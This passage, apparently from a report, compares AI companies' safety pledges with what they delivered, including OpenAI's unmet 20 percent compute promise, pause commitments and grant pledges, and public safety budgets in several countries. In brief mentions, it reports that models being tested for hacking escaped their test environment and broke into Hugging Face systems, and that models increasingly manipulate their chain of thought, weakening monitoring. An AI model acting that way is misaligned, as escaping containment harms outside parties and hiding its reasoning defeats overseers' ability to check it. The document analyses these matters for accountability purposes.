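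Either method can reward disclosure more than safety. Suppose company A spends $500 million on testing its models and publishes nothing, while company B spends $5 million and publishes a clear report. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, B would earn the points for testing and A would not. B's report is valuable because the public can examine it, but A may well have the safer models.

In the index, too, the five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest overall scores. The margin was small in one case, as Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also gives a company a chance to present favourable evidence.

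A company can also lose points for being open. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on its model only after the company had begun using it widely internally. Reviewers criticised this because a model could do harm inside a company before outsiders had checked it. A company that tested just as late but didn't say so would have avoided the criticism.

False or exaggerated claims are a bigger problem. The institute can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume their official reports are true. Wang and colleagues also relied on company documents. They excluded press reports, which made their scores more consistent but less complete. For example, Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, finishing in one week. That report could not lower OpenAI's score under the study's rules.

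Neither review measures spending. Wang and colleagues gave no extra credit for a larger budget, and the institute's survey produced only one staffing figure. A company could therefore raise its score by documenting work it already does, or double its safety research without changing its score.

### Whether companies that promise more do more

Four companies appear in both reviews, and both rank Google third among them and Meta fourth. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one item out of 30 on the White House commitments, while Anthropic had a clearer lead in the index. Two random rankings of four companies would agree on both third and fourth place about one time in 12, so the match is suggestive but not strong evidence. The two reviews also drew on many of the same kinds of company documents, collected about 18 months apart.

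The reviews differ more on how far apart the companies are. Meta earned 80 percent as many points as OpenAI for the White House commitments, but its index score was 58 percent of OpenAI's. The yes-or-no items probably hid differences in quality, because a company that barely met a standard earned the same point as one that far exceeded it.

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed two months later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Part of the second gap arises because the reviewers gave members two points for information sharing just for belonging to the forum. But those points add less than 7 percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes. The members are also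 among the largest AI developers, with more staff to test models and write reports.

Signing early did not guarantee a high score. Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments and scored 37 percent, below the average for the second group. Among the Seoul signatories in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored highest and Mistral lowest. The signatories averaged 1.45, compared with 0.67 for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign. Both of those companies still scored higher than Mistral, and Alibaba Cloud also scored higher than xAI. Signing may have raised some grades, since adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of the index's indicators.

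On average, companies that promise more seem to do more of what outsiders can see, but it is much less clear that the promises caused the difference. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed the White House commitments, so the study has no comparison group, and it has no scores from before July 2023. The researchers suspect that the first signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

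## Three kinds of pledge followed from announcement to outcome

Scored reviews compare many companies at one moment, but they can't show how managers inside one company acted on a promise or let it lapse. That requires following a single pledge over several years. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research has the fullest public record. The final outcomes of companies' promises to pause and the OpenAI Foundation's promise of grants aren't known yet.

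### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of a pledge of computing power for this work. In the opening lines, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the pledge but added "over the next four years" and named the purpose as superintelligence alignment.

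OpenAI promised safety a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which limits the promise to compute that the company already had, or had contracted for, by July 2023. The words "over the next four years" are less clear. They could mean that OpenAI would spread its use of the promised compute over four years, or they could refer to compute that suppliers had agreed to deliver during those years, which would make the total much larger.

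The team didn't know how to calculate the 20 percent either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said OpenAI had never explained it. The pledge might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

Safety's share of compute depends heavily on how the pledge is read, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 1 unit of compute in the first year and triples it every year, to 3, 9 and 27 units. The table gives safety's share for each year.

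| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first unit, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2 units |
| A fifth of the first unit, mostly in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2 units |
| A fifth of a unit every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8 units |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8 units |

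The most generous reading gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous, which is the first. Under the first reading, the company would keep its promise in full even as the safety share fell from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, and safety would get 0.5 percent of the 40 units the company used over the four years. A company that had promised nothing could easily do more. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 puts safety at about 3.6 percent of all compute, if research takes 60 percent of the total. That is higher than the share under the first reading from the second year on.

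### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

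The refusals are more informative than the low total, because a safety team might use little compute simply because its work needs few chips. The Superalignment team asked for more compute and didn't get it. It published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Both leaders of the team resigned in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left first and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Jan Leike left days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune (2024) also quotes him as saying the company was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about the implications of AGI. OpenAI then disbanded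 the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, within the company.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. This fits Westphal and Zajac's finding about powerful chief executives and unfulfilled plans. But another source told Kahn that the shortage dated from the team's first days, which would mean the crisis didn't start it.

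Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike gave his name, and his account of the shortage matches theirs. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026, the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If those older chips did a third of the work of newer ones, 2 percent of the chips would supply only about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

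The New Yorker's figure doesn't by itself prove a breach, since one schedule that Kahn's source thought possible started at 1 or 2 percent a year. But if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had good reason to tell the team, and closing the team after ten months would have made little sense.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter published in July 2024, five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give 20 percent "of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was. Their question left out the pledge's words "secured to date", and so treated a fixed amount of compute as a share of all the compute OpenAI had.

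Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes the promise as 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team, but he gave no figure for what safety research had received so far. Altman made the same point on social media, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024), and he also left out the phrase "secured to date".

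OpenAI's original announcement gives some support to this position. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main research bet but said it expected "many teams to contribute", so alignment research elsewhere in the company could count. General safety work is much harder to fit into the pledge. OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse and bias. If those efforts now count, OpenAI could meet the target largely with work it had already planned to do.

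| If the promise was to | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | Broken, since the team closed with far less than 20 percent |
| Superintelligence alignment anywhere in OpenAI | Open until July 2027, and outsiders can't check it |
| All safety work | Open until July 2027, and quite possibly met already |

The last row is plausible because OpenAI's compute has grown so much. In the invented example, the company would have to give safety work 0.2 units in total and would have 27 units in the fourth year alone. It could meet the whole pledge with less than three days of that year's compute.

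In defense of closing the team, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start. A separate team has to compete for chips with the groups that build products, while researchers inside those groups may be able to run safety experiments on models already in training. In their reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also favored testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That may be a sensible way to do safety research, but OpenAI had promised the compute for different research.

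When The New Yorker later asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing". Altman told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". One reply from a press office is weak evidence about a company this large, and OpenAI had alignment staff at the time. But Altman's remark suggests that the company could further broaden what it counts as safety work before the four years end.

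### Promises to pause

A company gives up nothing under a pause commitment until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in September 2023 to pause training more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. In 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too.

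Such conditions exist because a careful company that pauses alone loses its lead to less careful ones. But if every company that races adds to the risk, as in the first race model above, a pause makes everyone safer even when rivals carry on.

Critics can also object that conditional promises may never bind anyone. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their promises forever without pausing, because each is waiting for the other. Agreement is also harder with more companies. If five developers each had a 90 percent chance of joining a pause and decided independently, a pause that required all five would have only a 59 percent chance of happening.

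A company can weaken a commitment less visibly by raising the level of danger that triggers a pause, replacing "will" with "may", or letting its executives decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, without waiting for rivals. Two events led to the pause. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

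The company described its response in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- After the breach, it stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored this work case by case.
- For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release.
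- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended.
- It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, while much other work on Astra stayed paused.

OpenAI also adopted a small pause rule for individual runs. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is more precise than most pause commitments because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and an action, and it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

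OpenAI reported that these measures delayed its frontier research. According to Constantin, it also won't bill customers for the compute that the new monitoring uses. By contrast, Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down.

The pause was also limited. It lasted two weeks, about 4 percent of a year, and covered one stage of training. The hold on the largest run had no end date, and OpenAI itself would judge the evidence for lifting it. Nolan reported that on August 28 the company began training a much more powerful model. If this was the run on hold, the hold ended ten days after OpenAI announced it.

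The case also doesn't show that the written commitment caused the pause. OpenAI might have stopped after the Hugging Face breach even without a framework, because it had just lost control of its models in a way that harmed another company. The extra monitoring for Astra is better evidence that the threshold mattered, since OpenAI introduced it once it decided that the model might be at the Critical level.

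As a result, OpenAI plans to change the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the abilities of future models. There is a good case for this, because the company had not previously monitored all of its training runs that used tools, and the breach happened during testing. But a company that rewrites its rules just as a model approaches the highest danger level can also loosen them. Comparing what the old and new versions require for a model like Astra will show whether OpenAI did so.

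### Conditional calls for a slowdown

On September 6, less than three weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He thought documents like the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy should develop into widely mandated standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

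OpenAI checks whether its models are aligned mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing their reasoning down. A company that can't tell whether its models are aligned has trouble knowing when a pause commitment should apply.

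He also said OpenAI was still focusing its research on AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doubted that greatly accelerating this research was right for the field as a whole. He thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. But companies can always use this argument, because every advance by one gives the others a new reason to defend themselves. Pachocki warned against using it as "an excuse for recklessness".

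On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The company was therefore automating its work rapidly while its chief scientist asked the industry to slow down. In the race models, a company that feared the outcome and expected its rivals to continue would do the same, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

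Altman similarly said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In November, he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

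| 2026 | Who | Proposal | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development | For use if a slowdown becomes necessary |
| September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Voluntary slowdowns | Until shared safety standards exist |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A slowdown by the leading companies | Companies coordinate it |
| November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Limits on how smart AI gets | Companies agree, and safeguards come before each step up |

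Pachocki asked for the least coordination, writing that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But "as needed" leaves the decision entirely to the company. A pledge would be much easier to check if it named a training run, the evidence required to start it and the person who would judge that evidence. OpenAI's hold on its largest run came closest to this, because it named the run and described the evidence in general terms.

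### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, its term for work that helps society cope with the risks of AI. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported that the Foundation pledged on March 24, 2026, to grant at least $1 billion within a year.

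This pledge has an amount and a date, so outsiders can compare it with what the Foundation did:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overall commitment | $25 billion |
| Minimum for the year from March 2026 | $1 billion |
| Approved in about eight months, by early December 2026 | $1 billion |
| Paid out by then | Several hundred million dollars |
| Approved for AI safety | No published total |

The figures for December come from 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item. It also cites a tax filing, but that filing covers 2025, so the 2026 figures presumably come from the Foundation itself. The Foundation met its minimum more than three months early if approved grants count, but if only payments count, it still had several hundred million dollars to pay by late March 2027. Slow payment isn't necessarily a sign of a broken promise, since a three-year grant may sensibly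 be paid in stages.

In 2025, the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion approved in 2026 is about 24 times that. The increase passes two of the tests for whether a statement made a difference, because it came after the March announcement and departed sharply from the previous year. But the Foundation got its present form when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, about five months before the pledge, and that restructuring could have led to both the pledge and the grants.

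The sum is small compared with the Foundation's wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. One billion dollars is 0.6 percent of the total, and at $1 billion a year the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its overall commitment. The day after the pledge, Davidmanheim argued in *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) that the Foundation should spend tens of billions every year.

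Spending $10 billion a year would take about 6 percent of the stake. The Foundation would probably have to sell or borrow against OpenAI shares, and the value of those shares could fall. It would also have to find good projects quickly, which may be difficult in a field as small as safety research, although a lot of money could go to compute for outside researchers. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years has little reason to spread the money over 25 years.

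### How much of the money is for safety

The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes on its website: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Only AI resilience is mainly about risk, and it is broader than AI safety. Claw Times (2026), a minor news site, describes three parts of that programme: the effects of AI on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. The last includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

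Without a published breakdown of the $1 billion, outsiders can only set limits on how much goes to each purpose. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 community organisations (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The money supports local services, arts and journalism, and recipients may, but need not, use it to explore AI. If it is part of the $1 billion, at most $950 million remains for everything else, including medicine.

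Suppose the Foundation divided the $1 billion equally among its three programmes, and AI resilience divided its share equally among its three subjects. Model safety would get about $111 million, or 11 percent. If AI resilience instead got half of the total and spent 60 percent of that on model safety, model safety would get $300 million. Counting biosecurity as safety would raise both figures. A newspaper could therefore describe the same pledge as a billion dollars for AI safety or as medical charity with a safety programme, and the headline on Beaty's report presented it as a response to job losses.

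In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board. His appointment may lead the Foundation to spend more on model safety, but most of the announcements it featured around then were about other subjects, such as health data and forecasts for farmers. The Foundation also has a conflict of interest, because it would like to support independent testing of AI models, and nearly all of its wealth depends on the success of a company whose models the testers would examine.

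### Looking for a pledge that was kept

These cases are prominent partly because something went wrong or a lot of money was at stake, so they can't show how often companies keep their pledges. Suppose companies made 100 safety pledges and kept 80 of them. If journalists investigated half of the broken pledges and one in 20 of the kept ones, the public would read about ten failures and four successes. Companies would seem to have broken 71 percent of their pledges, when they had broken 20 percent. A single case can show how a pledge fails. The Superalignment case shows that a company can announce an amount of compute, leave its meaning open and then refuse requests for much less.

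A fair search should therefore include smaller promises. In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals on industrial policy and promised to support others in testing and challenging them. Four months later, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 projects run by independent organisations and described them as following through on that commitment. OpenAI seems to have kept the promise as worded. But the promise set no minimum, so one grant might have been enough, and the projects concern economic opportunity and society's resilience more than the technical safety of AI.

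Anthropic's goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks was more demanding. It concerned safety directly and had a deadline and a standard of success. Anthropic reported meeting it early. Among the pledges described so far, this is the best example of a stated priority leading to safety practice, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

Neither promise required the company to take much from its other work, but the 20 percent pledge did, at least in its first year. OpenAI's leaders had to decide every quarter whether to give chips to a safety team or to someone else. An independent record of those decisions would have settled most of the argument about whether OpenAI kept the pledge. OpenAI could still provide one by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, and how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment.

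## What governments and foundations spend on safety

Governments publish annual budgets, so comparing their statements on AI safety with their spending plans is easier than tracking how a company allocates its chips. The figures still need care because the amounts announced, approved and spent can differ. A minister might announce £100 million over four years, Parliament might approve £20 million for the first year, and the agency might spend only £15 million because it couldn't hire fast enough.

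Much of the money goes to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Some have dropped the word "safety" from their names.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Sunak as saying that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". He announced the institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

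In February 2025, a new government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Bias was no longer part of its work. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned in a letter that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, so research on losing control of AI remained within the institute's remit.

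Published budgets can't show whether renaming the institute led to more funding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute, recorded no research spending for it in 2024–25. DSIT says this is because the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", although it was more than a year old by then. Presumably the institute got its own budget line only in April 2025, and the department counted its earlier costs under other programmes.

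| Period | Institute's research budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66m | Original plan |
| 2025–26 | £69m | Revised plan |
| 2026–27 | £60m | Plan |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m in total | Four-year settlement |
| After October 2026 | £120m extra | Announcement |

The institute's budget for 2026–27 was 13 percent lower than the revised budget for the year before. DSIT (2026) attributes the cut to the Spending Review, which set government budgets for several years. The department's total research budget rose from £13,587 million to £14,056 million over the same period, so the institute's share fell from 0.51 to 0.43 percent. DSIT still listed "Technology You Can Trust" among its four priorities, but with a particular focus on protecting children online.

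In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year settlement. If the government spreads this over the last three years of the settlement, the institute will get an extra £40 million a year, for a total of £100 million a year. If the government spreads it over six years, the increase will be only £20 million a year.

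The announcement came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing over the summer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The timing suggests that public alarm helped raise the budget, although officials may have planned the increase earlier. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, leaving the institute with 29 percent of the new money for AI security.

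Comparing safety with the government's spending on AI development gives a better idea of its priorities. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) lists £1 billion to expand public computing for AI research and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies:

safety ÷ development = £240m ÷ (£1,000m + £500m) = 16%

The government committed 16 pence to the institute for every pound it committed to these two programmes. The October package raises that to 23 pence, because it added £120 million to the numerator and £60 million for Sovereign AI to the denominator. Both figures are rough, because the commitments cover different periods and the denominator leaves out smaller AI programmes. Safety researchers can also use some of the public computing.

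These figures are all plans, and DSIT's spending can differ considerably from its plans. DSIT describes its table of research budgets as context, not "a firm spending commitment". The National Audit Office (2025) found that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about 5 percent of its budget. The following year, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which DSIT also funds, had a research budget of £184 million but spent about £152 million in total. The annual report's chart of spending has no separate entry for the AI Security Institute, so the £69 million shouldn't be read as money spent.

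The institute's capacity is better documented, and it goes beyond a symbolic response to the Bletchley summit. DSIT reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute has also advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing.

But the institute's access to models depends on developers' goodwill. A minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* said developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access". According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A larger budget alone would not have let the institute test that model.

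Reorganisation could also delay the institute's work while officials settle who is in charge, even if it keeps its full budget. In July 2026, the government was setting up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that this would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly.

### The United States

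Congress evidently didn't reduce the American institute's appropriation when "safety" was removed from its name. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress set aside up to $10 million again in fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

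Politicians and officials have proposed much larger sums:

| Annual amount | Stage |
|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Appropriated by Congress for fiscal 2026 |
| $20m | Authorised in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
| $28m | Requested by the Trump administration for fiscal 2027 |
| $100m | Proposed in an amendment to the bill, then withdrawn |

The committee voted unanimously to write the center into law. The bill authorises $20 million, but the center can't use any of it until Congress passes a separate appropriation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million.

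The administration's request is stronger evidence of priority than its size suggests, because NIST would lose money elsewhere. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would cut the agency's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though two thirds of the drop comes from one-off projects that Congress had added. AI is the only programme with an increase, from $56 million to $73 million, with 34 new positions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the center's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million, so the center would receive the whole $17 million increase and NIST's other AI work would stay at $45 million.

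Only part of the $28 million would be for safety. Gates and Szakal list tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, but also the global adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". The administration also proposed cutting about $707 million from the government's main civilian cyberdefence agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). That is about 40 times the proposed increase for the center, which also tests for cyberattack risks.

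*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

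Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought working more closely with the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, and a better-funded center would protect the public less if it couldn't publish unfavourable results.

The government has pledged much more money for AI in science. In July 2026, it pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The center's $10 million is 0.2 percent of that sum, or 1 percent on an annual basis if the pledge covers five years.

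### The European Union, Canada and Singapore

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Union's AI Office can legally demand documents from companies and test their models itself. The European Commission set it up in 2024 with about €46.5 million, and it had more than 125 staff by 2025. The office also promotes AI research and adoption, so only some of its staff work on safety. In 2025, it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help testing models for dangers such as loss of control.

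The Commission announced far more money for AI development. Its InvestAI initiative, also from 2025, aims to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. The AI Office's launch budget is about 0.2 percent of that fund. However, the Commission expects private investors to supply much of the €200 billion, and a fundraising target is even further from actual spending than a budget plan is.

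Canada's 2024 federal budget funded AI computing and AI safety in one package, which makes the two easier to compare. It promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million, or 2.1 percent of the total, for a safety institute that opened that November. The institute's funding covers five years, an average of C$10 million a year. It can't compel companies to hand over their models.

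In 2024, Singapore named an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology, including privacy tools, so the amount for AI safety is smaller. The government has also committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). The S$50 million equals at most 5 percent of that amount, though some of the larger sum may also pay for safety research.

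| | Money for the institute | Access to companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60m planned for 2026–27, before the October increase | Voluntary |
| United States | Up to $10m a year | Voluntary |
| European Union | About €46.5m at launch, for all the AI Office's work | Office can require it |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | Voluntary |
| Singapore | S$50m for the host centre, from 2022 | Voluntary |

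The European, Canadian and Singaporean figures date from the launch of each body or its host, so they don't show what the institutes have spent since. The table still shows why a budget alone is a poor measure of a government's commitment. The British institute has the largest annual budget for safety testing but must ask companies for access. The AI Office can demand access, but it funds its safety work from a budget that also covers other tasks.

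### Public research grants

Governments also pay universities and other outside researchers to work on AI safety. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in research grants. One programme, the Challenge Fund, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In 2025, the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with support from partners including Anthropic. These totals may overlap, so adding them could count some grants twice.

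UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, plans to spend £240 million on large-scale computing in 2026–27, as much as the AI Security Institute's four-year funding settlement. The computers will serve many sciences as well as AI.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It funded research on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions, and Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, paid part of the cost. This makes the programme harder to use as evidence of the government's priorities, because the government might have spent less or started later without the donation.

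Today the NSF describes its AI funding mainly in terms of goals other than safety. NSF's *Super Intelligence* lists the aims as new discoveries, benefits to American business, a trained workforce and global leadership. In September 2026, the NSF launched a center to give researchers more access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

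Such programmes can help safety research indirectly. Obernolte argued for a shared national computing resource partly because researchers need it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". A project on why models deceive their users would count as safety research, but the chips it used would appear in the budget as general AI infrastructure. Public spending on AI safety is therefore somewhat larger than the named programmes suggest. To find out how much larger, someone would have to classify the individual projects.

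### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known foundation to have ranked AI safety as a high priority and funded it. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The foundation compares causes by importance (how much harm or benefit is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are spending) and tractability (how much extra money could achieve). An uncertain danger that hardly anyone works on can therefore rank above a familiar problem that already receives billions.

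In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's head, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in a published essay. He put the chance of AI transforming society within 20 years at at least 10 percent and argued that very few funders were preparing for it. Karnofsky was choosing between causes that competed for the same donors' money, which a survey respondent who rates safety "very important" does not have to do.

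Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety grew after 2015, when it gave about $1.2 million to a safety research programme. It gave $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and in 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its AI safety grants in 2023 totalled about $46 million, according to a tally by the writer Stephen McAleese. In early 2025, it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million on them.

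This record meets two of the conditions for treating a stated priority as a cause of investment, because the large grants came after the statement and far exceeded the earlier ones. The same donors might have funded the work without a formal ranking, but this is hard to tell because the organisation used the ranking to decide where to send money. A company's safety principles are rarely tied so directly to its budget.

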